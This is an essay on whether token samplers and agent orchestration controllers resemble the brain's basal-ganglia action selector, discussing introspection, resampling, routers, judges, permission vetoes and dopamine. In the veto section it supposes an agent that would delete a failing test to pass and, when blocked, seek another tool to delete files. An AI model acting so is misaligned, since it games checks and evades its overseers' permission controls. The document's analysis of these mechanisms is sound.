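If the network prepares its choices, it might also be able to tell a word it had prepared from one that someone else inserted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the reply themselves, using a random word such as "bread". Then they asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically answered that the word was an accident.

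The researchers then repeated the conversation with the same text, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the network's activity at positions before the inserted word. The model's answers now often treated the word as intentional, and sometimes included a made-up reason for thinking of bread. Adding the pattern afterwards, while the model was processing the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The researchers also compared these trials with trials that injected an unrelated concept and trials with no injection, so an arbitrary disturbance was not enough to produce the effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

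So when these models judge whether a word was theirs, they seem to compare it with what the network was representing before the word appeared. It is less clear how much information they have about that earlier state. In a related test, models have to notice a concept injected into their activity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that open models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably identify the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues trace this kind of detection largely to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A model's answer about its intentions may therefore depend a good deal on how developers trained it to talk.

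Brains also keep track of which events they caused. When a person moves their eyes, the brain sends a command to the eye muscles and a copy to areas that process vision, which use it to compensate for the movement. This is why the world looks steady when a person glances to the side but seems to jump when they press gently on the edge of an eye, because the press moves the eye without a command.

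The brain copies a command that it has already issued, so the copy carries the result of selection. A language model has no such copy. The state that Anthropic changed exists before the draw, which makes it more like an intention than a copy of a command. After the draw, the network receives the chosen token as ordinary text, with no separate signal marking it as the sampler's choice.

If the sampler itself had drawn "bread" at that point, despite the word's low probability, the network would have received exactly the same text as in Anthropic's experiment and performed the same computation, so the model should disown the word just as often. By this test, a word counts as the model's own if it agrees with the network's earlier state, whether or not the sampler picked it.

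This could be evidence that the sampler isn't part of the agent. It isn't conclusive, because people also disown slips of the tongue, and nobody infers that the parts of the brain that produced the slip belong to someone else.

### Measuring what a draw settles

Researchers can test whether a network has already made a choice by trying to decode it from the network's internal state before the draw. Gong's results show why this isn't enough. The hardest cases in that task were letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong place. A simple classifier reading the network's activity could tell these from real matches almost perfectly, but the model's own answers separated them only a little better than chance. The network therefore contained information that mostly didn't affect its answers. Similarly, a tool call that a researcher can decode early may not be the one the agent will make.

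Resampling is a better measurement, since it tests whether changing the draw changes the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues used it to find forks in GPT-3.5's answers.

Suppose an agent will either run the tests or edit the file, and its next token will be A with a probability of 60 percent or B with 40 percent. If it runs the tests 95 percent of the time after either token, the draw hardly matters, because the network had more or less settled the action already. If it runs them 98 percent of the time after A and 5 percent after B, the draw almost entirely determines the action. The token probabilities are the same in both cases, so similar probabilities give the sampler a real choice only if the tokens also tend to lead to different actions.

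The same approach can be applied to a whole run. Given the same text, the network computes the same scores (apart from tiny numerical differences between runs), so if an agent does different things on different runs of the same prompt in the same conditions, the differences come from the sampler's draws. Let *q* be the chance, at any point, that the run will end with the tests. Each draw moves *q* up or down until it reaches 1 or 0. Before a draw, the possible moves average out to zero, and it follows that

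expected sum of the squared moves = q₀ × (1 − q₀)

where q₀ is the chance at the start. This is how much the draws have to settle between them. If q₀ is 0.5, the total is 0.25. A single fork that sends *q* straight to 1 or 0 uses up all of it, and so would an average of 25 draws that each move *q* by 0.1. If q₀ is 0.99, the total is about 0.01 and the sampler has almost nothing left to decide. In the example with tokens A and B, the second case gives that one draw 87 percent of everything still open at that point.

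For GPT-3.5, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a whole answer would contain no sampled token that greatly changed the mix of final answers. With two possible answers, "greatly" meant a shift at least as large as one from 50–50 to about 92–8. The average chance was between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task. This suggests that the sampler settles a lot, but the estimated chance is probably too low, since the later work on small models showed that noise can easily look like such a shift when there are so few continuations per token.

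*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three forks in a small Llama model solving school mathematics problems. In one, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the host of the birthday party. The word "invited" was among its top three options in place of the comma and would have led to the right answer. Weakening an internal tendency to favour common tokens moved "invited" to the top. A lucky draw could also have picked it without any change to the network. These are illustrations rather than a systematic test, but they show how a network can have the better continuation available while the outcome still depends on what happens at one token.

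Resampling can't show whether the network had a plan that the drawn token then overrode. Testing for this requires forcing a token that conflicts with the plan and checking whether the text returns to the plan. In the rhyme example, this would mean changing a word in the middle of the line and checking whether the line still ends in "rabbit". A study published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested something similar on a larger scale by inserting whole passages into a model's side of a conversation. Models sometimes returned to the answer they would otherwise have given, mainly when the inserted text conflicted with their preferences. Differences in style mainly affected whether they flagged the text as foreign. A choice that survives this kind of interference was probably settled in the network and only expressed through the sampler.

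Both readings are therefore likely to be right about different draws. The network has probably largely settled the choice before most draws, but not before the few where the text could go in different directions. Even then, the sampler's influence is mostly chance, because the random number determines the outcome when the scores are nearly equal. The sampler does cause one of several competing continuations to go ahead, which satisfies the argument's third premise in a weak sense, but it is a poor match for a selector that is supposed to let the best-supported action through.

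## Orchestration controllers as selectors

A token sampler mostly picks words, and only a few of its draws change what an agent does, whereas an orchestration controller handles whole actions. If a model writes a request to delete a file, the file isn't deleted until the controller runs the request, and the controller can block it. The controller therefore looks like a better counterpart to the basal ganglia, although blocking an action is different from choosing between actions. Much of what a typical controller does involves neither blocking nor choosing.

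### One cycle of the control loop

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the model outputs a request to run the program's tests. The controller parses the model's text to find the tool's name and arguments, then checks the request against a list of permitted tools. It runs the tests, returns the results to the model, and then continues, retries or stops. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* traces the popularity of this loop to schemes such as ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

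| Step | What the controller does | Does it choose among rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | Assembles instructions, history and stored notes | Sometimes, if the notes don't all fit |
| Parse the output | Turns text into a tool call or reports an error | No |
| Check permission | Passes or blocks the call | No |
| Run the tool | Carries out the call | No |
| Return the result | Adds the output to the history | No |
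| Retry or stop | Continues, repeats the step or ends the run | Yes, but often by a fixed rule |

Information can compete for the limited room in a prompt. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Generative Agents that scores its stored memories by how recent, important and relevant they are, and uses the scores to decide which to retrieve. The scores are a common currency, much like salience. But this step selects information, so it is closer to the gating of working memory than to action selection.

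A typical rule for the last step is to stop when the tests pass or after ten attempts. The limit on attempts works like a crude form of urgency, because it eventually ends the process without favouring any particular repair.

### One proposal and a veto

The simplest controllers control actions only through a permission check. This resembles disinhibition in that the tool stays off until the controller lets a call through, and the controller doesn't supply the call. But the controller receives only one proposal at a time, so it has no saliences to compare, no competing action to switch to and no current selection to protect. It is closer to the Go/NoGo gates in models of working memory than to a full selector.

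Repeated vetoes can still change what an agent ends up doing. Suppose the model would delete the failing test with a probability of 70 percent, edit the code with 20 percent and ask the user with 10 percent. The controller blocks the deletion and reports this to the model. If the model drops that option and otherwise keeps its preferences, it will now edit the code two times in three and ask the user one time in three. The veto ruled out the favourite, but the two-to-one ratio between the remaining options came from the model. (A real model might react to the refusal in some other way, for instance by looking for a different tool that can delete files.)

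### A router

A router chooses which of several tools or models gets a job that only one can have. How well it meets the requirements for a selector depends on how it chooses.

The simplest router applies a list of rules in order. Requests that contain program code go to the programming model, other requests longer than 10,000 words go to a model for long texts, and the rest go to the cheapest model. This router switches cleanly, but it has no common currency. A 200-page contract that quotes one line of code goes to the programming model because the rule about code comes first. The router could also switch back and forth between two models if a conversation without code hovers around 10,000 words because the controller keeps trimming old messages. A developer could prevent this by making the router switch back only when the length falls below 8,000 words, which would give the current model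 the persistence that Redgrave and colleagues asked of a selector.

A better router compares scores. Suppose a small model succeeds 70 percent of the time at a cost of 1, and a large model succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 5. If success is worth 10, the small model has a net expected value of 6 and the large one has 4, so the router chooses the small model. If success is worth 100, the values are 69 and 85, and it chooses the large one. This router measures both options in a common currency, so its choice depends on how much success is worth. SayCan, a 2022 robot system that Sumers and colleagues discuss, does something similar with actions. It has a limited set of actions, so it can score every one with help from a language model.

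Even a scoring router differs from the basal ganglia in the 2001 model, where the saliences come from elsewhere. In the example, the router computes the scores itself, instead of receiving them from the two language models, and also selects which model to use.

### A judge

Some controllers ask a model for several drafts of the next action and have a judge pick one. This is the closest of the three cases to a selector. The drafts compete for one place, the judge scores them on the same scale, and the controller discards the rest so they can't interfere. Sumers and colleagues give Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that explores several lines of reasoning, as an example of a system that proposes, evaluates and selects.

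Orchestration controllers usually lack persistence unless someone adds it. Suppose an agent could fix a crash in two places, and the judge's scores for the two plans average 7.1 and 7.0. If each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the slightly worse plan will score higher about 44 percent of the time. An agent that reruns the judge at every step could keep abandoning half-finished repairs. Adding one point to the score of the plan in progress would cut the chance of switching to between 6 and 10 percent per step. In the robot model, the feedback loop through the thalamus provides this persistence.

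Another difference is that all the drafts usually come from one model, whereas hunger and fear are separate systems in conflict. The judge is also often a language model, in which case the comparison happens inside a trained network, and the controller only calls the judge and acts on its answer. Someone who thinks the agent is the model could accept the judge as part of the agent, because it is also a model, and still leave out the controller.

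### Rules in a fixed order

Most controller code consists of rules with conditions, and such rules can conflict. Sumers and colleagues reproduce an example from Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, a thermostat with four rules. Between 70 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit, it does nothing. Below 32 degrees, it calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater. Below 70 degrees with the furnace off, it turns the furnace on. Above 72 degrees with the furnace on, it turns the furnace off.

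At 20 degrees with the furnace off, the second and third rules both apply. The rules only define what the thermostat could do, so it also needs a way to select which rule to follow. The simplest way is to go down the list and use the first rule that applies, in which case the thermostat calls for repairs. Markov algorithms, which rewrite text using rules ranked in this way, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

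A controller that refuses forbidden calls, then stops if the budget has run out, then retries if the tests have failed, works in the same way. It applies a ranking that somebody fixed in advance, whereas the central switch that Redgrave and colleagues described compares how strongly each option is supported. The two can look alike because all of the controller's code is in one place. But the fixed ranking gives the controller the main weakness of Brooks's layered robots. A developer who adds an eleventh rule to a list of ten has to work out which of eleven places is right for it.

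For permission checks, the fixed ranking is an advantage. If a strong enough preference could override a check, the check would fail just when the model most strongly favored a forbidden action. This is a good reason for this part of a controller to differ from the basal ganglia.

Fixed rules are sometimes labelled "basal ganglia" even when they don't model them. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes simulated robots in which a trained network scores five actions and picks the highest. A fixed layer of "instinct rules" can override the network's choice in set situations, without comparing it with anything. When a robot gets stuck, for example, the layer switches to a signalling or exploring action with a probability of 20 percent, which rises towards 95 percent if the robot stays stuck. The section on this layer has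 "basal ganglia" in its heading, but Montes-Gonzalez says the layer does not implement a model of them.

### From ACT-R to language agents

The link between if-then rules and the basal ganglia is older than language models and comes from cognitive architectures, programs meant to reproduce the general organisation of human thought. One of the best known is ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson. Its rules, called productions, test the contents of several buffers, small stores for things such as the current goal or what the person is looking at. According to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, ACT-R can check the conditions of tens of thousands of productions in parallel about every 50 milliseconds. Carrying out a production moves information from one buffer to another.

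In ACT-R, a procedural module, which researchers have associated with the basal ganglia, chooses the next production. *Conditional Routing of Information to the Cortex* (Stocco, Lebiere and Anderson, 2010) develops this idea into a model of the circuit. It proposes that the basal ganglia direct signals between pairs of cortical regions, selecting the source of a transfer separately from its destination. When someone reads a number aloud, for instance, the source might be a visual region and the destination a speech region.

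*Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* describes a simulation of the basal ganglia with neural properties taken from measurements. The simulation took 34 to 44 milliseconds to move from one simple action to the next, and 59 to 73 milliseconds when the action involved routing information between cortical areas. Both ranges are close to ACT-R's 50 milliseconds, although neither includes it. Such a circuit could therefore work at roughly the right speed, but a circuit elsewhere might too. *The Brain's Router* proposes that a network in the cortex does the routing instead.

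If Stocco and colleagues are right, the basal ganglia are more like an orchestration controller than the 2001 model suggests. In that model, the selector receives only the salience of each option, whereas in ACT-R the selector's rules check the contents of the buffers and send information from one place to another, much as a router does. However, the resemblance is partly a result of ACT-R's design. ACT-R is a computer program made of if-then rules, and its designers chose that form before anyone matched its parts to the brain, so it isn't surprising that it resembles another program made of if-then rules. The similarity is evidence about the brain only to the extent that ACT-R's mapping is correct.

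Sumers and colleagues applied this tradition to language models in 2023 with a framework called CoALA. It treats a language model as a set of probabilistic productions, because the model assigns different probabilities to the many possible continuations of a text. As with the thermostat's rules, something then has to control which productions take effect. CoALA bases this control mainly on Soar, another cognitive architecture, which proposes possible actions, ranks them and carries out the best. If several actions tie, Soar creates a subgoal of resolving the tie, so a close contest delays the choice, as it does in Bogacz and Gurney's theory.

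CoALA uses a similar cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and executing actions. Existing agents often skipped evaluating and selecting. Sumers and colleagues compare five agents, listing ReAct and two others as only proposing, SayCan as evaluating, and Tree of Thoughts as proposing, evaluating and selecting. All five date from 2022 or 2023, and some later controllers do more.

CoALA also counts the decision code as part of the agent. It divides an agent's procedural memory, its knowledge of how to do things, into the language model's weights and the agent's own code, which includes the code for making decisions. The argument from the brain reaches the same conclusion, but CoALA adopts it as a way to organise designs and doesn't argue for it. Someone who thinks the agent is only the model could still use the framework by reading "agent" as "system".

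### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, from April 2026, stresses the contrast between this arrangement and a brain, where the parts that predict, select actions and correct errors are densely connected and influence each other continuously. In a typical AI agent, a trained model makes the predictions, while engineered code handles permissions, retries, stopping and much of the memory. The two exchange only text in a format the code can read. The paper calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body.

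The narrowness of this channel matters for the comparison with the basal ganglia because a selector that works by salience needs information about how strong each proposal is, which the channel loses. A model may write the same tool call whether it is almost certain that it should run the tests or only slightly prefers this to editing the code, and the controller then receives the same text. Asking the model to state its confidence restores some of the lost information, but the paper points out that developers would first have to know which hidden quantities matter and how to express them.

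The cut also makes agents sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as the prompt format or the way memories are written down. Changing these can change an agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same. The behaviour therefore depends on the controller, but this doesn't show that the controller is part of the agent, since people's behaviour also depends on things outside them, such as the layout of a form.

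The paper mentions the debate over the "extended mind", in which some philosophers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. It notes that AI agents are an unusual case, because the outside part can include functions often treated as central to thinking, such as memory and action selection. But the paper uses the term "not as a metaphysical claim", only as a label for how engineers divide up control, so supporters of the argument from the brain can't cite it as endorsing their view. The same facts fit both the view that the agent extends beyond the model and the view that the agent relies on outside equipment to select its actions.

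As developers train models on the results of using tools, choices about which tool to use and when to stop can also move from the controller's code into the model. Suppose an agent used to stop because of a rule in its controller, and its successor stops at the same points because the model has learned to. On the view that the agent is the model, the controller stopped the original agent, but the successor stops itself. If a component's role determines whether it is part of the agent, as the argument's fourth premise requires, the stopping mechanism was part of the original agent too. This second view avoids the odd result that two systems with identical behaviour differ in what their agents do, though the result may not seem odd to someone who cares about how behaviour is produced.

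### Removing a module

In neuroscience, inactivating a structure is one of the best ways to find out what it does. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) reports what look like similar experiments on AI agents. In each trial, a model read about a situation and answered with one of six codes: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or invalid. In the veto trials, the model's default answer would be option A, but a cue to stop made "veto" correct. The veto score was the share of correct answers on these trials minus the share of unnecessary changes on trials with an irrelevant cue, so a perfect score was 1.

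The agent's veto score was 0.99 with all modules on and −0.01 with the veto module off. Turning that module off left the agent's response to changed reasons at about 0.98 and its response to memories at about 0.8. Removing the reasons module reduced the score for reasons to −0.04, while the veto score remained at 0.95. The full analysis covered 57,816 trials, and the effects appeared in all seven collections of prompts.

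This result is weak evidence that each module does its own job, because the modules were settings in the instructions to the model, not separate software. In this test, the prompt also included what Jia calls a "module-lesion rule". So the same model received the cue to stop in both conditions, and the drop from 0.99 to about zero may mostly reflect the model following an instruction to behave as if it had no veto. A person with an undamaged brain would produce the same pattern by obeying such an instruction.

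Another of Jia's experiments did use separate code. The models sometimes received decisive information that belonged to a different case. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, followed this misplaced information 96 percent of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3-max did so 53 percent of the time. Jia then passed the same recorded answers through a short program that checked whether the information belonged to the current case and deferred if it didn't. Acceptance fell to 3 percent for both models. Since the answers hadn't changed, the drop must come from the program.

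This is good evidence that a controller can change which action goes through, at least when it can tell which case the information belongs to. But the program checked one answer at a time, so the result shows a veto rather than a choice among rivals. Jia makes no claim about whether the systems are agents. A removal test couldn't settle that question, because removing any effective block changes the outcome, even if the block runs on another company's server.

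### Controllers with beliefs

A May 2026 proposal would bring controllers much closer to the theory of the basal ganglia. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the controller should track the probabilities of various possibilities, update them as evidence arrives, and choose the option with the highest expected value. The language models can stay as they are, and the controller treats their messages as evidence of varying reliability.

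One of their examples is an agent that has to find out whether a system failure was caused by a memory leak, a race condition (a fault in the timing of parallel processes) or a change in an outside service. The controller asks specialised models to inspect the logs or review recent changes. For each message it gets back, the controller works out how likely that message would be under each possible cause, raises this likelihood to the power of a reliability weight, and multiplies the cause's current probability by the result. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It can stop when one cause is probable enough.

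This is essentially the rule that Bogacz and Gurney proposed for the basal ganglia. The salience of a cause is the logarithm of its starting probability, plus the weighted evidence for it so far, and the reliability weight acts as the gain. Unlike a token sampler, this controller can wait for more evidence. Suppose the three causes start out equally likely, and every message is twice as likely if the cause is a memory leak than if it is either of the others. The probability of a leak rises with each message, to 50, 67, 80, 89 and then 94 percent, so with a threshold of 90 percent, the controller stops after the fifth message. If the messages have a reliability weight of one half, it needs nine.

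The expected values also let the controller compare different actions on one scale. Suppose an agent has written code that has an 80 percent chance of working. Delivering working code is worth 10, delivering broken code is worth −10, and handing the job to a person is worth 0. The controller can also run a perfectly reliable test, which subtracts 1 from the outcome's value, and hand over the job if the code fails. Delivering the code now has an expected value of 6 and testing it first has a value of 7, so the controller runs the test. If the code has a 95 percent chance of working, delivering it now has a value of 9 and testing it first has a value of 8.5, so the controller skips the test.

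Papamarkou and colleagues offer worked examples but no experimental results, and they concede that there is limited evidence that simpler controllers, which rely on prompts and set workflows, perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities. They suggest giving less weight to messages from the same model, because these tend to share its mistakes and five that agree may be little better evidence than one. They also warn against using a model's token probabilities as the controller's beliefs. Those probabilities can be spread across several wordings of the same answer, and the next word can be highly probable even when the outcome of the task is uncertain.

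If developers build controllers like this, the third premise of the argument will be true of those controllers in a much stronger sense than it is of a permission check, because they would compare competing options, respond to the strength of the evidence and delay close decisions.

### Whose choice is it?

One objection even to a controller like this is that a developer wrote its rules, so perhaps the developer chooses and the controller only carries out those choices. On this view, when a controller blocks the deletion of a file, the developer blocked it in advance.

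The objection is too strong. The developer chose a general rule without knowing about this file. In the system failure example, the developer might set the threshold at 90 percent without knowing which cause the controller would settle on. Developers also determine what a language model is like, by choosing its training data and rewarding some answers over others. If this made every later choice the developer's, the model wouldn't choose anything either. Redgrave and colleagues expected the weights behind selection in animals to be partly inherited, but we don't conclude from this that evolution made an animal's decision to flee a predator.

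The comparison with evolution is imperfect because evolution has no intentions, while a developer may have written a rule to overrule the agent. A bank's software can block an employee's purchase that exceeds the limit on a company card, but the software is not part of the employee. Many permission checks are similar, in that the company running the agent would keep them if it replaced the model and would not want the agent to be able to change them. Sumers and colleagues warn that agents able to rewrite their own code could subvert their designers' intentions. In 2023, they knew of no language agent that learned new decision-making procedures.

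A router or a judge is usually there to help the system do its task well, so the fact that a developer wrote it is a weaker reason to treat it as an outside constraint. The objection is therefore strongest against vetoes, which are also the controllers that select least.

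## How selectors are tuned and taught

Developers write the rules of most controllers and choose the temperature of most samplers. The basal ganglia need adjusting too, but they have no developer to do it. An animal should try more things in an unfamiliar place than it does at home, and one that never learned from its choices would keep repeating the bad ones. Much of this adjustment depends on dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release, mainly in the striatum.

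Dopamine seems to have two roles. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, brief bursts of dopamine update the animal's learned values for its options, while the background level determines how strongly those values influence its choices. Suppose a rat has learned that the left of two levers usually delivers more food. A burst after an unexpected pellet from that lever raises the rat's estimate of the lever's value. A change in the background level affects how consistently the rat acts on that estimate, but doesn't change the estimate itself.

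### Learning from reward

The bursts change the connections from the cortex to the striatum. In the learning rules that Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, simulated, the change in a connection's strength depends on three factors. In simplified form,

Δw = η × D × E

Here η is the learning rate, a constant. *D* is the dopamine signal relative to its normal level, and represents the reward the animal received minus the reward it expected. *E* is the eligibility trace, a fading record of the connection's recent activity. It becomes positive when the cortical neuron fires just before the striatal one and negative when they fire in the opposite order.

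The trace is necessary because a reward usually arrives after the neurons behind the action have stopped firing, and because dopamine reaches many connections at once. Dopamine changes only the connections that have a trace, so the credit goes to those that took part in the action.

Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. A mouse that picks each lever half the time expects 0.5, so a reward gives *D* = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a trace of 0.8, the connection grows by 0.04. Once the mouse picks the left lever nine times in ten, it expects 0.9, and the same reward adds only 0.008. If the left lever then gives nothing, *D* is −0.9 and the connection shrinks by 0.072.

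Striatal neurons of the direct route follow this rule, and those of the indirect route change in the opposite direction. In the model in *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, a good outcome makes the direct route more sensitive and the indirect route less so, and a bad outcome does the reverse. A rewarded action therefore gets more support and less opposition the next time.

Sosis and Rubin tried three versions of the rule on two simple tasks, choosing between actions and estimating how much reward to expect, and no version did well at both. Sosis and Rubin suggest that different parts of the striatum, and so of the brain's selector, may learn by different rules.

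### Background dopamine and temperature

Temperature looks like the natural counterpart of background dopamine. Formal models of learning often use softmax to turn an animal's learned values into choices. A parameter β, which is 1 divided by the temperature, describes how consistently the animal picks the best option. The higher β is, the more the animal exploits what it already knows instead of exploring.

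Humphries, Khamassi and Gurney (2012), in *Dopaminergic control of the exploration-exploitation trade-off via the basal ganglia*, tested whether dopamine could do the job of β. They used a version of the 2001 model in which dopamine has a level *d* between 0 and 1. It multiplies the input to the direct route by 1 + d and the input to the indirect route by 1 − d. They then read the circuit's outputs as probabilities:

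pᵢ = (1 − yᵢ) / Σₖ (1 − yₖ)

where yᵢ is the inhibitory output for action *i*, so the least inhibited action is the most likely.

With ten actions and 100 random sets of saliences, more dopamine reliably made the action probabilities more peaked. The effect held for 2 to 100 actions and came almost entirely from the direct route. In this respect, raising dopamine works like lowering temperature.

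But the circuit's targets also receive excitation directly from the cortex. When Humphries and colleagues added a target to their model, more dopamine always made the choice more consistent if the inhibition divided the excitation. If the inhibition was subtracted instead, more dopamine could make the choice more consistent, less consistent or neither, depending on the strength of the connection and the target's threshold. The same rise in dopamine might therefore make an animal's eye movements more predictable and its walking less so, whereas lowering a sampler's temperature always makes the top token more likely.

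The results of the robot experiments in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* are more complicated. The robot had the same foraging task as before, and a trial counted as a success if the robot first found and followed a wall and later carried a cylinder to a nest.

| Simulated dopamine | What the robot did | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.12 | Moved slowly, or stopped for long periods | None |
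| 0.20 to 0.28 | Switched cleanly between behaviours | All 30 |
| 0.40 and 0.43 | Mixed losing behaviours into the winning one and switched often | Fewer than half |
| 0.46 | Mixed behaviours and failed to grasp cylinders | None |

At 0.03, the robot was motionless for an average of 38 seconds of each two-minute trial, even though its drives were strong enough to make it act. A sampler can't fail this way, because it picks a token at any temperature.

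High dopamine made the robot less decisive, but it made Humphries and colleagues' model favor the leading action more strongly. The circuits are closely related, and much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers read the output. Suppose there are two actions and the resting output is 0.17. With little dopamine, the outputs are 0.10 for the leading action and 0.17 for its rival. With more dopamine, they fall to 0 and 0.12. If the outputs are read as probabilities, the leader's share rises slightly, from 52 to 53 percent. If they are read as gates, the leader's gate goes from 41 percent open to fully open, but the rival's goes from shut to 29 percent open, so the rival starts to interfere with the leader.

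This interference explains most of the extra switching. At dopamine levels of 0.40 and 0.43, successful trials took an average of 21 bouts of behaviour, when seven would have been enough. When the researchers let only the winner control the wheels, the number fell to about nine. Commands from the losing behaviours had been pushing the robot off course, so it lost contact with the wall and had to search for it again. The circuit did not select behaviours at random, although an observer who saw only the switching might describe the robot as exploring.

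Dopamine also affects persistence, which a sampler doesn't have. In simulations without the robot, a competing action sometimes needed 176 percent of the current winner's salience to displace it. This advantage peaked at intermediate dopamine levels. Changing the dopamine level could therefore change which action won, whereas changing a sampler's temperature never changes the ranking of tokens.

Dopamine also differs from softmax temperature when options are equally good on average. Suppose one lever always pays 5 and another pays 0 or 10 with equal chances. If both levers score 5, softmax picks each half the time at every temperature. In the model used in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, the two striatal routes together learn both the average reward and how variable it is, and a higher background level of dopamine favours the riskier lever.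 On this account, dopamine changes what the animal prefers as well as how consistently it follows its preferences.

Animal experiments only partly support the comparison between dopamine and temperature. Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, found that blocking dopamine receptors greatly increased random choices without affecting the rats' ability to learn, as Humphries and colleagues' model predicts. But Beeler (2012), in *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, describes mice with raised dopamine whose choices also depended less on past rewards, while the simplest version of the theory predicts that their choices would depend more on them.

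An intermediate optimum would reconcile the two. When Humphries and colleagues gave their model a learning task with three pairs of symbols, it chose the better symbol most often at a moderate dopamine level, and less often with none or a lot. The robot also did best in the middle of the range. A sampler can also have a best temperature for a given task, but its consistency keeps rising as the temperature falls.

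In people, sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, affected the temperature that best fitted their choices, but not their learning rate. *Computational psychopharmacology*, which reviews this result, adds that the effect appeared only for gains and that its meaning is open to interpretation. A fitted temperature summarises behaviour, so several mechanisms could produce the same temperature. For example, doubling every learned value has the same effect in softmax as halving the temperature, so a change in learning can look like a change in how choices are made.

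I'd expect

 temperature to remain a useful description of an animal's choices, but it is a poor description of what dopamine does in the circuit.

### Variation that serves learning

Learning by trial and error requires variation between trials, and songbirds have a brain circuit that produces it. A young zebra finch starts with something like babbling, then varies its song for weeks as it learns to match an adult's. The circuit runs through the basal ganglia and the thalamus to a region called LMAN, which sends signals to the motor areas for song. Birds need this circuit to learn a song but not to sing one they already know.

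In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee temporarily silenced LMAN in young finches, and their songs immediately became much less variable. Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005) studied adult finches, which sing more variably when alone than when courting a female. Destroying LMAN removed this difference. Briefly stimulating LMAN during a song changed particular features of the syllable the bird was singing, so the loop can also push the song in a specific direction.

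LMAN resembles cortex and isn't part of the basal ganglia. Goldberg and Fee later found that young finches kept babbling after losing the basal ganglia part of the loop, but not after losing the thalamic part. The experiments therefore show that the loop adds variation, but they don't show that the basal ganglia generate it.

A token sampler can play a similar role while a model is being trained. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Greedy decoding would make every attempt practically the same, leaving nothing to compare. Williams's REINFORCE (1992), a classic rule for this kind of training, has the same three factors as the rule for the striatum: a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and an eligibility term.

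In the earlier example, the network gave "run" a probability of 63 percent and "read" 23 percent. Suppose the sampler draws "read", the attempt receives a reward of 1, and the baseline is 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the rule trains the network on this chance draw by pushing the score of "read" up in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.23), or about 0.38, and the score of "run" down in proportion to 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.31.

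Training changes the network's weights but not the sampler, the code that draws each token. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so the sampler still adds variation but the network no longer learns from it. In the striatum, by contrast, learning changes connections within the selector itself and continues throughout the animal's life.

### Who sets the temperature

Companies differ in how much control they give users over temperature. DeepSeek has recommended different temperatures for different kinds of work, while OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 for its first reasoning models in 2024.

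Some brain models let the agent's own experience adjust the setting. *Enhancing reinforcement learning models by including direct and indirect pathways improves performance* imitates dopamine with the formula

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × average reward

If β can range from 1 to 5, an agent with an average reward of 0.2 gets a β of 1.8 and explores a good deal, while one with an average of 0.8 gets 4.2 and mostly repeats what works. A person still picks the two limits, but the agent's average reward determines where β falls between them.

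An ordinary language model doesn't receive its temperature as an input, so it can only infer the temperature from the tokens in the text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred whether its temperature was high or low. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting influenced the report.

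Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard: a model must know its own state more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation. In their experiments, models judging their own temperature didn't meet this standard, since anyone who reads a strange sentence can guess that the temperature was high.

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDeco, a system in which the model sets its own sampling parameters. AutoDeco adds two small networks that take the main network's internal state as input at every step. One predicts a temperature for the next token and the other predicts a top-p cutoff. The main network stays frozen while these two are trained.

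Nobody knows the right temperature for each token, so the additions are trained to make the next token in a recorded solution more probable. If that token is "run", which has the highest score, lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/2 increases its probability from 63 to 84 percent. If it is "read", raising the temperature to 2 increases its probability from 23 to 29 percent. The additions therefore learn to recognise places where the highest-scoring token is likely to be wrong. Because that token is usually right, Wang and colleagues ignored a large share of the easy tokens, for example 60 percent, to keep the predicted temperatures from becoming too low.

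A normal top-p cutoff either keeps a token or drops it, but the training method requires gradual changes. So during training, Wang and colleagues reduced a token's probability smoothly the further it fell beyond the cutoff.

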